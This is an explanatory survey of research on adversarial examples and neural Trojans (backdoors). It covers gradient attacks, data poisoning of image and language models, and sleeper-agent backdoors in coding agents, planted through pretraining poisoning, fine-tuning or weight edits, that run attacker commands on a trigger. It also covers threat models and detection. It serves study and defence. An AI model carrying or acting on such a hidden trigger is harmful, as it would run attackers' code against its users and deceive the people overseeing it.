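# What research on neural Trojans has learned from adversarial examples

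## Adversarial examples and Trojans: what they are and how they are related

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model trained without tampering gets it wrong. A neural Trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that someone plants in a model before it is used and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Both attacks target neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind most systems that recognise images or speech or produce text. Research on adversarial examples in neural networks began in 2013 and research on Trojans in 2017, and many of the methods used to defend against Trojans come from the older field. How well those methods work against Trojans depends on what the two attacks have in common.

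A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into a score for each possible answer and outputs the answer with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often millions of them. During training, an algorithm runs labelled examples through the network, measures how wrong the scores are with a number called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The direction of each adjustment comes from the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight moved a little. With the weights held fixed, the same calculation can be applied to the input to find whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss. An attacker can therefore use this calculation to look for inputs on which the model fails.

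### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose an image and a wrong label, then searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output that label. They found such a change for every image they tried. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

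A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained adversarial examples with simple arithmetic in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and the weights have average magnitude $m$. An attacker who can change each input by up to $\epsilon$ can increase the score by $\epsilon m n$ by raising every input with a positive weight and lowering every input with a negative weight. This increase grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than $\epsilon$. Random noise has little effect on the score because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

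This argument led to a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, it raised the error rate of a simple linear digit classifier to 99.9% and that of a neural network to 89.4%. Deep networks are not linear, though, even close to a given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity premise and found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many separate linear pieces of the network's function. The sum $\epsilon m n$ is therefore a good guide to how tiny changes add up, but it does not accurately describe a deep network.

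Since the slope changes along the way, it pays to take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which became the standard attack after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied it closely. The attacker fixes a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes, for instance all those that move no pixel by more than $\epsilon$, starts from a random point inside it, and repeats

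$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. If a step leaves the allowed set, the projection $\Pi$ replaces the result with the nearest point inside. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer replaces $y$ with that answer and takes steps that decrease the loss instead of increasing it.

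This kind of search could get stuck at a low local maximum of the loss, so the attacker restarts it from several random points. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They also trained networks on the examples PGD produced, a defence known as adversarial training.

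PGD tailors a change to one image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether a single change could fool a network on most images. Their algorithm goes through a sample of images and builds up one perturbation. Whenever the current perturbation does not fool the network on an image, the algorithm computes the smallest additional change that would alter the network's answer, adds it, and shrinks the total back to the size limit. They computed such perturbations from 10,000 training photographs and changed each pixel value by at most 10, on a scale that runs to about 250. Added to 50,000 new photographs, the perturbations changed the predicted label for between 78% and 94% of them, depending on which of six networks was attacked.

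A universal adversarial perturbation is the closest thing to a trigger in a model without a Trojan. An attacker who plants a trigger can choose the label it produces, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not specify a target label when they searched for their perturbation. In the network they examined, most of the perturbed images were still given one of a few dominant labels.

### Trojans

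*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) credits the first backdoor attack in deep learning to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a trained model. *BadNets* considers a dishonest trainer with two aims. The model must do well on the user's held-out test examples, or the user will reject it. It must also give an answer that an honestly trained model would not give whenever the input carries the trigger. Attackers have the same aims for language models. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes an attacker who combines one loss that preserves ordinary behaviour with another that enforces the triggered behaviour, and uses a single coefficient to balance them.

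Gu and colleagues inserted Trojans by poisoning the training data. They copied some of the training images, added the trigger, gave the copies the target label and trained as usual. Their simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of a handwritten digit, which they had checked was dark in every clean image. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without poisoned data, and at most 0.09% of images with the trigger did not get the target label. They also put a Trojan in a street-sign detector, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector labelled 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, and the Trojan lowered average accuracy on clean signs from 90.0% to 89.3%. When they stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign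 near their office and photographed it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In the same year, *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) introduced the word "Trojan" for hidden malicious functions in a network bought from a vendor. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker doesn't need to control the original training or have the training data. The attacker takes a published model, alters it and republishes it. To do this, the attacker chooses the trigger's shape and position, uses gradient descent to find the pixel values that most strongly activate a chosen neuron, and briefly retrains the model to link that neuron to the target output. Across five networks, for tasks from face recognition to driving, the attack added an average of 2.35% to the error on ordinary test data and produced the target output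 on about 97% of inputs with the trigger. Gradient search over inputs, the basic method for making adversarial examples, was thus used in Trojan attacks from the first year of the Trojan literature.

Gu and colleagues saw the two problems as separate. They described adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models" and expected Trojans to remain possible even if those bugs were fixed, because neural networks are meant to recognize a property of an input and treat inputs that have it specially. A Trojan uses this ability as intended, but for a purpose the user does not know about.

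### One linear classifier, attacked both ways

In an invented example, a classifier adds up 1,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and accepts a case if the total is above zero. It rejects a case whose total is −0.8. An attacker who can change each input by 0.1 raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. This increases the total by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, to 0.2, so the classifier accepts the case. If the attacker had chosen each direction at random, the total would typically have shifted by about 0.03.

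In a linear model, the worst direction is the same for every case, so this change is also a universal perturbation. It flips every rejected case with a score between −1 and 0, but not a case with a score of −3.

Now suppose we add a 1,001st input that is zero in all clean data and has a weight of 5. On clean data the new term is 5 × 0 = 0, so the scores don't change, and no test on clean data, however large, can distinguish the two classifiers. Setting the extra input to 1 raises the score by 5. The case that scored −3 now scores 2, and the classifier accepts it.

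Training on clean data would never produce that weight of 5. When an input is always zero, its weight has no effect on the loss, so the weight's gradient is zero and it stays where it started. If an attacker adds training examples in which the extra input is 1 and the label is "accept", those examples alone determine the weight, and training raises it until the model accepts them. The dark corner pixel in the digit experiment is a real input of this kind.

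Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved a general version. If the clean data leave some directions of the input space unused, an attacker can use any of those directions as a trigger. A learner that minimises its training error will then, with high probability, be accurate on clean data and wrong on triggered data. The attacker needs enough poisoned examples, but they can be a vanishingly small share of the training set. If the input space has far more dimensions than the data occupy, even a random direction works, so the attacker need not know what the data look like. Some learning problems have no spare capacity of this kind, and the attack cannot succeed on them.

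Much of this seems to carry over to deep networks, even though no weight in them belongs to the trigger alone. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied Trojaned vision transformers, which are networks that process an image as a series of patches. They fed the models the same images with and without the trigger and averaged the difference in internal activations, which gave a single direction per model. Then they removed that direction from the weights. Across 33 models, the average attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that produce the target) fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The removal did not work well for one type of trigger on one dataset. The procedure requires knowledge of the trigger, so it is not a defence, but the results suggest that a deep network can hold a Trojan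 in something close to the extra input of the linear example, located among its internal features instead of its pixels.

Karayalçin and colleagues also describe the relation between the two attacks differently from the *BadNets* paper. On one account, adversarial examples exist because models learn superficial patterns that happen to correlate with the right label in the training data. A trigger is then a special case, a superficial pattern that somebody put there. The two views are compatible because they involve the same mechanism and differ only on where the pattern came from. A defender who has only the finished model has no direct record of the pattern's origin.

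### A joint formula

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, wrote both attacks as one optimisation problem. The attacker starts with a clean model $\theta_0$ and a set $\mathcal{T}$ of inputs $x$ to attack, each with a desired wrong answer $t_x$. The attacker may add a change $r$ to each input and may replace $\theta_0$ with an altered model $\theta$. With the loss written as it was for PGD, the problem is

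$$\min_{\theta:\; d(\theta,\theta_0)\le\delta} \;\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{T}} \;\; \min_{\|r\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+r,\, t_x).$$

The loss $L$ now measures how far the model is from giving the answer the attacker wants. The inner minimum is over input changes no larger than $\epsilon$, and the sum averages the result over all the inputs under attack. The outer minimum is over altered models whose predictions on other inputs differ from the clean model's by at most $\delta$, as measured by $d$.

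Several familiar attacks are special cases of the formula. If $\delta$ is zero, the model cannot change, and attacking a single input amounts to searching for an adversarial example. If $\epsilon$ is zero, the inputs cannot change, so the attacker must alter the model until it gets those exact inputs wrong, which is plain poisoning. If both can change, but the input change and the target must be the same for every input, the attack is a Trojan. The shared input change is the trigger, which is formally a universal perturbation for which the attacker has prepared the model.

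This last case best fits a fixed sticker or pixel. Many later attacks use triggers that vary from one input to the next, so the inputs share a rule for making the change rather than the change itself. The formula also leaves out what the attacker knows or can access, since it describes only the attacker's aims.

Altering the input reduces fidelity, which is how closely the attacked input resembles the original. Altering the model reduces specificity, which is how well the attack leaves other inputs alone. A successful attack must reduce at least one of them. In the linear example, the adversarial attacker reduces only fidelity, by making 1,000 small changes to the input. The Trojan reduces fidelity with one larger change but loses no specificity on clean data, because no clean case uses the extra input. An attacker who wanted to flip the case at −0.8 without changing its input would have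 to alter weights that other cases rely on, which would flip some of those cases as well.

To see how the two losses interact, Pang and colleagues built an attack that alternates between adjusting the input and retraining the model. They compared it with PGD alone and with poisoning alone on four image datasets: small photographs of objects (CIFAR10), a 20-class subset of ImageNet, skin lesions, and traffic signs. They attacked 1,000 test images from each dataset, with a randomly chosen wrong answer as the target for each image, and measured side effects on the remaining test images. They scaled each loss so that 1 is the loss from the corresponding single attack at the same level of success.

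A small increase in one loss allowed a large reduction in the other. On traffic signs, with the model's confidence in the wrong answer held at 0.9, raising the fidelity loss from 0 to 0.05 cut the specificity loss by more than 0.48. On CIFAR10, raising the specificity loss from 0 to 0.1 cut the fidelity loss by 0.37 (the paper has "specificity" both times, evidently by mistake). Combining the attacks also produced higher confidence in the wrong answer than either attack alone. On skin lesions, average confidence was about 0.25 for PGD with a fidelity loss of 0.2, about 0.4 for poisoning with a specificity loss of 0.2, and more than 0.8 for the joint attack with both losses.

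Pang and colleagues explain this geometrically. To make the model misclassify an unchanged input, the attacker has to push the boundary between two classes out around it, and the resulting bulge also takes in other inputs. If the attacker also moves the input part of the way toward the boundary, the bulge can be lower, and in a space of many dimensions its volume shrinks much faster than its height. They proved that the proportional reduction in other inputs affected is always greater than the proportional change to the input, assuming that there are two classes, the boundary starts flat and bulges as part of a sphere, and data are evenly spread inside the bulge.

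The relative scale makes some of these effects look larger than they are. Poisoning alone lowered the traffic-sign model's accuracy by just 0.27%, so the saving of 0.48 amounts to roughly 0.13 percentage points. On the ImageNet subset, poisoning alone lowered accuracy by 3.83%, so the same relative saving would be larger in absolute terms. Some gain is also expected because the joint attacker can change both the input and the model, while each single attacker can change only one. These measurements also cover attacks on one input at a time, which are not Trojans. To test Trojans, the group modified the attack of Liu, Ma and colleagues, which chooses a trigger before retraining the model, so that it optimised the trigger and model together. At equal trigger size and transparency, the success rate rose by as much as 39 percentage points on traffic signs. If a defender checks only for unusual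 inputs or only for unusual models, a joint attacker can change the one being checked less and the other more.

### Who has to search

The joint formula leaves out timing, which is the most important difference between the two attacks. An adversarial attacker acts after training, on fixed weights they did not choose, and has to search for an input that makes the model fail, using gradients, many steps and restarts. The defender's task is to make that search fail. With a Trojan, the attacker chooses the trigger first and then has the model fitted to it. *CUBA* (2025), a paper on backdoors that cause errors without one fixed target, draws the same distinction between backdoor attacks, which change the model's parameters during training, and universal perturbations, which act on an unchanged model. Even if the Trojan's maker uses gradients to design the trigger, that work is finished before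 anyone else receives the model, and the attacker then only has to apply the trigger, such as a sticker.

The defender therefore has to search for a trigger without knowing what it looks like, which target it produces, or whether the model contains a Trojan at all. Waiting for symptoms may not help, because *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) notes that backdoors "can stay hidden indefinitely until activated by an input". The defender can instead run the adversarial attacker's search on the suspect model and see whether it finds a trigger. This works immediately in the linear example, because the gradient with respect to the extra input is 5, which is 500 times its size for any other input. A deep network, however, may respond to a trigger only when most of it is present, and then the gradient at a clean image can contain little information about it.

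Success is also harder for a defender to recognise. An adversarial attacker is finished after finding any input that fools the model, but a defender who finds a pattern that sends most images to one label must still work out whether somebody planted it, because networks without Trojans have universal perturbations too.

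## Stating the threat model: what each side controls and knows

A defender who holds the training data can look for poisoned examples in it, and one who holds the weights can use them to search for a trigger. A defender who can only query a hosted model can do neither. It therefore helps to write a threat model, a statement of what each side controls and knows, before choosing a defence. Researchers studying adversarial examples learned the value of threat models from a long run of failed defences. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that other researchers soon broke most proposed defences, and they attributed much of this to poor testing.

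### What a threat model contains

Carlini and colleagues define a threat model as the conditions under which a defence should hold and exactly what the defence guarantees. Without one, either no experiment can prove the defence wrong, or anyone can do so trivially with an attack it was never meant to stop. A threat model usually includes assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

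An attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. The maker of a malware detector, for example, may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

The capabilities are what the attacker can change and by how much. For adversarial examples, the budget is usually the limit $\epsilon$ on the input change, under some measure of distance $\mathcal{D}$. Fixing this budget makes it possible to define how badly a model $f$ can fail:

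$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right].$$

This is the worst loss $L$ that the attacker can cause within the budget, averaged over ordinary inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$. An attack that exceeds the budget does not break the defence, though it may be worth knowing about.

The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, which includes the weights and gradients, to black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs. At every level of access, the defender should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule known in security as Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep a small secret, as cryptographers keep a key, provided it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

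Carlini and colleagues mentioned that an attacker without limits might plant a Trojan or flip bits in the weights, but they placed such attacks outside their scope. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency, covers both adversarial examples and Trojans, and also records the stage of learning at which an attack takes place. It lists six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, the model's parameters, the test inputs and the source code; query access; and a limit on whether the attacker can change labels. An adversarial example requires control of the test inputs, and a Trojan planted by poisoning also requires control of the training data. NIST notes that such Trojans are the only attacks in the literature on predictive models that require both.

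### Three routes into a model

Some attackers can only contribute data. Developers usually train a language model on a huge collection of web text (pretraining), then on smaller, selected datasets that teach it to follow instructions and use tools (post-training). Anyone can put text on the web. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) describes an attacker who can add at most 0.1% of the pretraining text and does not know the model's design, the rest of the data or the software that will later surround the model. This is less than black-box access, because the model does not exist yet and nobody can query it. At most, the attacker can practise on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the real one. The developer can inspect the data, the training run and the weights, although there is far too much data to read. A customer who rents the finished model sees only its outputs.

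Other attackers control the training itself. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) considers an attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and publishes the result. The attacker picks the data, the training method, the trigger and the target, and so has full white-box access. After publication, the attacker loses that control and cannot choose who downloads the model or what software they run it in. Whoever downloads it has white-box access to the weights but never sees the training data. If the attacker instead offers the model as a hosted service, the customer has only black-box access.

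The third route is to edit a finished model. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can change the stored weights before deployment but does not control the victim's software or computers. This attacker needs white-box access to the weights but does not need the original training data. A dishonest uploader has that access, as does an employee who can write to the weights. A compromised account or storage system could also provide it, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). The defender receives the weights and may be able to get the unedited originals for comparison.

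### Why the usual labels are ambiguous

In research on adversarial examples, "white-box" can only describe the attacker, because the defender owns the model. With Trojans, either side may lack something the other has, and authors use the same terms differently. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the label to the defender, who counts as white-box with access to the model's internals, the training data or both, so they need a separate category to record whether the defender can inspect the data. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) applies "white-box" to the attacker in the supply chain, and only while the model is being trained or built.

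*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) uses a single label to describe both the attacker's and the defender's access. In its white-box setting, both have full access to the weights, the training process and the training data. In its black-box setting, the defender can only query the model, and the attacker can only influence it indirectly, for instance by putting stickers on stop signs in the hope that photographs of them end up in the training data. Everything else is grey-box. The paper's example of grey-box access is a defender who has the weights but not the training data, which describes most people who download a model. But its examples of white-box access include a defender who fine-tunes a model from a public repository, so the same person could fall under both labels.

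The label that applies can also change over time. Someone who poisons web text has no access to the future model, but if the developer later publishes the weights, the attacker gains white-box access before using the trigger. A usable threat model therefore needs to specify who has access, to what and at which stage. For example, "the defender has white-box access to the weights and no access to the training data" is clearer than "a white-box defence".

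### What limits the attacker

A size limit on the input change makes less sense for a Trojan than for an adversarial example. The Post-it note in the street-sign experiment changed some pixels far more than any usual $\epsilon$ would allow. The attacker instead tries to poison few examples, preserve clean accuracy and keep the trigger inconspicuous.

How much a trigger's visibility matters depends on who looks at the inputs, and some triggers may not look suspicious. Hu and colleagues tested a trigger consisting of any file path containing a certain company's name. A user at that company would include such a path in an ordinary request, so the attacker would not need to supply or change the input. NIST's requirement that the attacker control the test data does not hold for this kind of trigger.

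Abbasi and colleagues measure an attack's stealth by the change in clean accuracy, $\Delta\mathrm{CA} = \mathrm{CA}_{\text{post}} - \mathrm{CA}_{\text{pre}}$, where a smaller drop means a stealthier attack. Someone who downloads a model can calculate this change only if they also have a clean version. Ordinary testing is also very unlikely to find the trigger. For rare failures in general, Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

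### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Earlier studies of pretraining usually expressed the amount of data an attacker must poison as a share of the training data (the poisoning rate), often 0.1%. If attacks required a fixed share, larger models would be safer, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to poison more documents. For a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), 0.1% would be roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

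Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The Trojan was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how unpredictable it is, by more than 50.

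The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The same pattern appeared when the group resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German. It also appeared in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate.

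One possible reason comes from the linear classifier with an extra input, where clean examples do not affect the trigger's weight, so adding more of them does not dilute the poison. The classifier is an imperfect match for real language models. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching Trojan, and they did not test whether a Trojan planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training.

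Hu and colleagues did test this, with a more harmful target: a command that downloads and runs the attacker's code. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents, which are models connected to tools that can run commands. With the file-path trigger and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 500,000 documents, the attack success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. A prompt counted as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, so these rates are not comparable with success rates for single attempts. A model that produced the command on 8% of attempts at every prompt would score about 93%.

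They also tried much less poison, using a rare string as the trigger. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% for a model trained at the 0.1% rate. That is ten times the 250 documents that worked for gibberish, but these documents were shorter, and their total of about 500,000 tokens is close to the 420,000 in the earlier study. The amount of poison needed may not grow with the model, but it seems to depend heavily on the behaviour the attacker wants and the training that follows, so the figure of 250 documents may not apply to every Trojan.

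### Attackers who control the training or the weights

In November 2026 Microsoft published two warnings about attackers with more access. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run malicious code. *Kerkoporta*, which shares three authors with that report, reports measurements for poisoned checkpoints.

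Syros and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on about 2,400 clean records of coding sessions plus poisoned ones. At poisoning rates up to 10%, the Trojan never worked on unfamiliar software projects. At 50%, it worked on 94.8% of triggered inputs for the smaller model and 84.1% for the larger. Someone posting text on the web could not realistically reach that rate, but an attacker who controls the training set can choose any rate. The 50% figure also isn't comparable to poisoning rates in pretraining, which are shares of billions of tokens.

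The main drawback for this attacker is reduced clean performance. On a benchmark of fixing software bugs, poisoned fine-tuning lowered the smaller model's score from 42.9% to 38.1% and the larger one's from 54.3% to 47.4%. A short phase of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, then raised the smaller model's score to 40.9% and its attack success rate to 96.2%. The larger model's score barely changed, at 47.3%, although it came close to the original if runs that timed out are excluded. On a second benchmark, of command-line tasks, the smaller poisoned model outscored the clean original, 35.6% to 31.0%, so a good benchmark score is no evidence that a downloaded model is clean.

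The other warning, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), concerns edited weights, which Zeng and colleagues studied by planting Trojans in three open-weight models. They changed fewer than ten neurons in each model and poisoned no training data. In the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, the edit produced the target on at least 98.8% of triggered inputs. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the rate for one type of trigger ranged from 51.0% to 83.7%, depending on how many examples the researchers used to fit the edit. None of the models produced the target on the ordinary inputs tested. The edited 27-billion-parameter model completed 37 of 88 command-line tasks, compared with 41 for the original, a difference that could be due to chance. The success rates come from the models' predictions on recorded sessions, not from agents acting freely. Pogorelec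 reports that Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether a defender could detect the edits without the original weights. They had two AI models audit 114 edited and 103 unedited checkpoints. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited checkpoints. It wrongly flagged only one unedited checkpoint but gave no verdict on the other 102. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly cleared 93% of the unedited checkpoints, but it identified only 56% of the edited ones and wrongly cleared 41%. A statistical detector based partly on features that AI auditors had used did better, flagging 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and 3 of 31 unedited ones in a held-out test set.

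These results are encouraging but narrow. All the edited checkpoints came from the same family of edits to the same three models, so the detector may do worse on other kinds of edits. False alarms would also be a problem for a public repository. If one model in 1,000 were edited, scanning all 1,000 would produce about 97 false alarms and find the edited one roughly nine times out of ten. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a co-author whom Pogorelec quotes, said that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. In that comparison, ordinary fine-tuning appears as small changes in many places, while these edits appear as large changes in a few. A digital signature can help authenticate the originals by proving who signed them and that nobody has changed them since, but it does not prove that they were safe when signed.

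### A threat model for a downloaded model

Suppose a software company wants to run an open-weight language model as a coding agent on its own servers. It has found a fine-tuned model on a public repository, and the uploader names the base model. The company's threat model might read as follows.

- The attacker's goal is to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice when a trigger appears, and otherwise to match the advertised performance. Ordinary mistakes and poor code are out of scope.
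- The attacker may have poisoned web text before the base model was trained, controlled the fine-tuning, or edited the weights at any time before the company downloaded them.
- The attacker knows the weights, the public software in which the agent runs and every check the company uses. The attacker does not know the company's private code or any random choices the company makes after the download.
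- After the download, the attacker cannot change the weights or reach the company's servers, but can place text in public web pages and software packages that the agent may read.
- An attacker who poisoned web text could add up to 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. An attacker who controlled the fine-tuning could poison any share of that data. In every case, benchmark scores must stay within three percentage points of those advertised.
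- The trigger can be any text, including a date, a file path or another string that turns up without the attacker's help.
- The company has white-box access to the downloaded weights and to those of the base model, enough computing power to fine-tune them, and 300 test tasks that its own engineers wrote. It has no training data, no record of the training and no model that it knows to be clean. It does not know the trigger or the exact command.
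- The checks succeed if they reject at least 95% of test models with Trojans planted by each of the three routes, and at most 5% of clean ones. The people who plant the test Trojans must know how the checks work.

The company can choose the percentages, but it has to set some, or no result could show that the checks had failed. The 300 trusted tasks matter because, as Abad and colleagues note, most research on Trojan defences assumes that the defender has a set of clean examples. The random choices matter because the attacker has to commit first and, as Souly and colleagues point out, the defender can adapt the inspection afterwards.

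The company should also plan for a Trojan that passes every check. Zeng and colleagues advise keeping credentials and production systems out of an agent's reach and requiring a person to approve important commands. Comparing the two sets of weights may reveal an edit made after the base model's release, but a Trojan from poisoned pretraining text would be present in both. The company would then have to search for the trigger without a clean model for comparison.

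## Judging what carries over from one model to another

The software company could train a small model, plant a Trojan in it and see which checks find it. The result would help only if it carried over to the model the company downloaded. Attackers face the same problem when they prepare poisoned data for a model that someone else will train. Researchers first studied this question with adversarial examples, which often fool models other than the one used to make them, a tendency called transferability. With Trojans, "transfer" can mean that poisoned data prepared on one model plants a Trojan in another, that models built from a Trojaned model inherit its Trojan, or that a detector developed on some models works on others. These depend on different mechanisms, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

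### Why adversarial examples transfer

Two models trained separately share no weights, so a change computed from one model's gradients need not affect the other. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it often does because both models learned from similar data. They define a feature as any function $f$ of the input. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst allowed change $\delta$:

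$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] > 0 \quad\text{(useful)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 \quad\text{(robust)}.$$

A non-robust feature helps a model on ordinary inputs, but a small change to the input can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so models learn these features along with robust ones. Two models trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same non-robust features, so a change that reverses them will fool both.

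To test whether fragile features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each training image, altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and labelled it accordingly. They then trained new networks only on these images, whose labels all looked wrong to a person, and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the networks scored 63.3% when the wrong classes were random and 43.7% when all images of one class received the same wrong label, for example when every dog was labelled a cat. The lower score is stronger evidence because a network that relied on the visible dog would have learned to call dogs cats, so it must have learned the correct classes from the tiny changes.

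Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on images altered in this way using a ResNet-50, a common image network. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that learned more from these images. Five designs is a small sample, and the group accepts that adversarial examples may have other causes. Their account implies that transfer should be weaker between models that learn different features because their designs or data differ.

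### Poison prepared on a surrogate

The poisoned images in the *BadNets* experiments had wrong labels, so a person checking the data could notice them. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) found that just adding a trigger to such images rarely works. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of ten classes. A network can already recognise a bird by its appearance, so learning the trigger does little to improve its accuracy in training.

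Turner and colleagues solved this problem by using a separately trained model, the surrogate, to craft adversarial perturbations that made the images hard for a network to classify but not for a person. They then added the trigger. If the perturbation transfers, the images are also hard for the victim network to learn, and the trigger becomes the easiest clue to the label. With 75 poisoned images among 50,000, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half the classes. The trained network classified the poisoned images poorly once the trigger was removed, which suggests that it had relied on the trigger. The attack still worked, though less well, when the surrogate had a very different design and was trained on a different dataset.

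In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues repeated this attack and several others, changing one part of the setup at a time and running each version 100 times. They also tested a hidden-trigger attack, which alters correctly labelled images so that a network represents them internally much as it represents images with the trigger. The trigger never appears in the training data.

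| Setup | Clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues | Hidden-trigger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original experiment | 86% | 69% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 80% | 18% |
| Standard data preparation | 1% | 11% |
| Perturbation limit of 8 on a 255-point scale (previously 16) | 10% | 59% |
| Victim of a different design from the surrogate | 86% | 2% |

The clean-label figure in the last row matches the first because the original experiment already used different designs for the surrogate and the victim. The attack did transfer, but it failed under standard data preparation, which includes randomly cropping and flipping the training images. Turner and colleagues had already found that cropping and flipping defeat a trigger placed in one corner, and that a trigger designed to withstand them worked better with this preparation than without it. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the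 one-corner trigger, so their 1% is evidence of how fragile that version was, not a limit on clean-label poisoning in general.

The hidden-trigger attack depended much more on the surrogate. Its success rate on a ResNet-18 was 18% with poison apparently prepared on the same design, and 2% with poison prepared on another. An attack with no trigger, which makes a network misclassify one chosen image, also did worse when the designs differed. Poison prepared on a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on that design, 25% on a second and 8% on a third.

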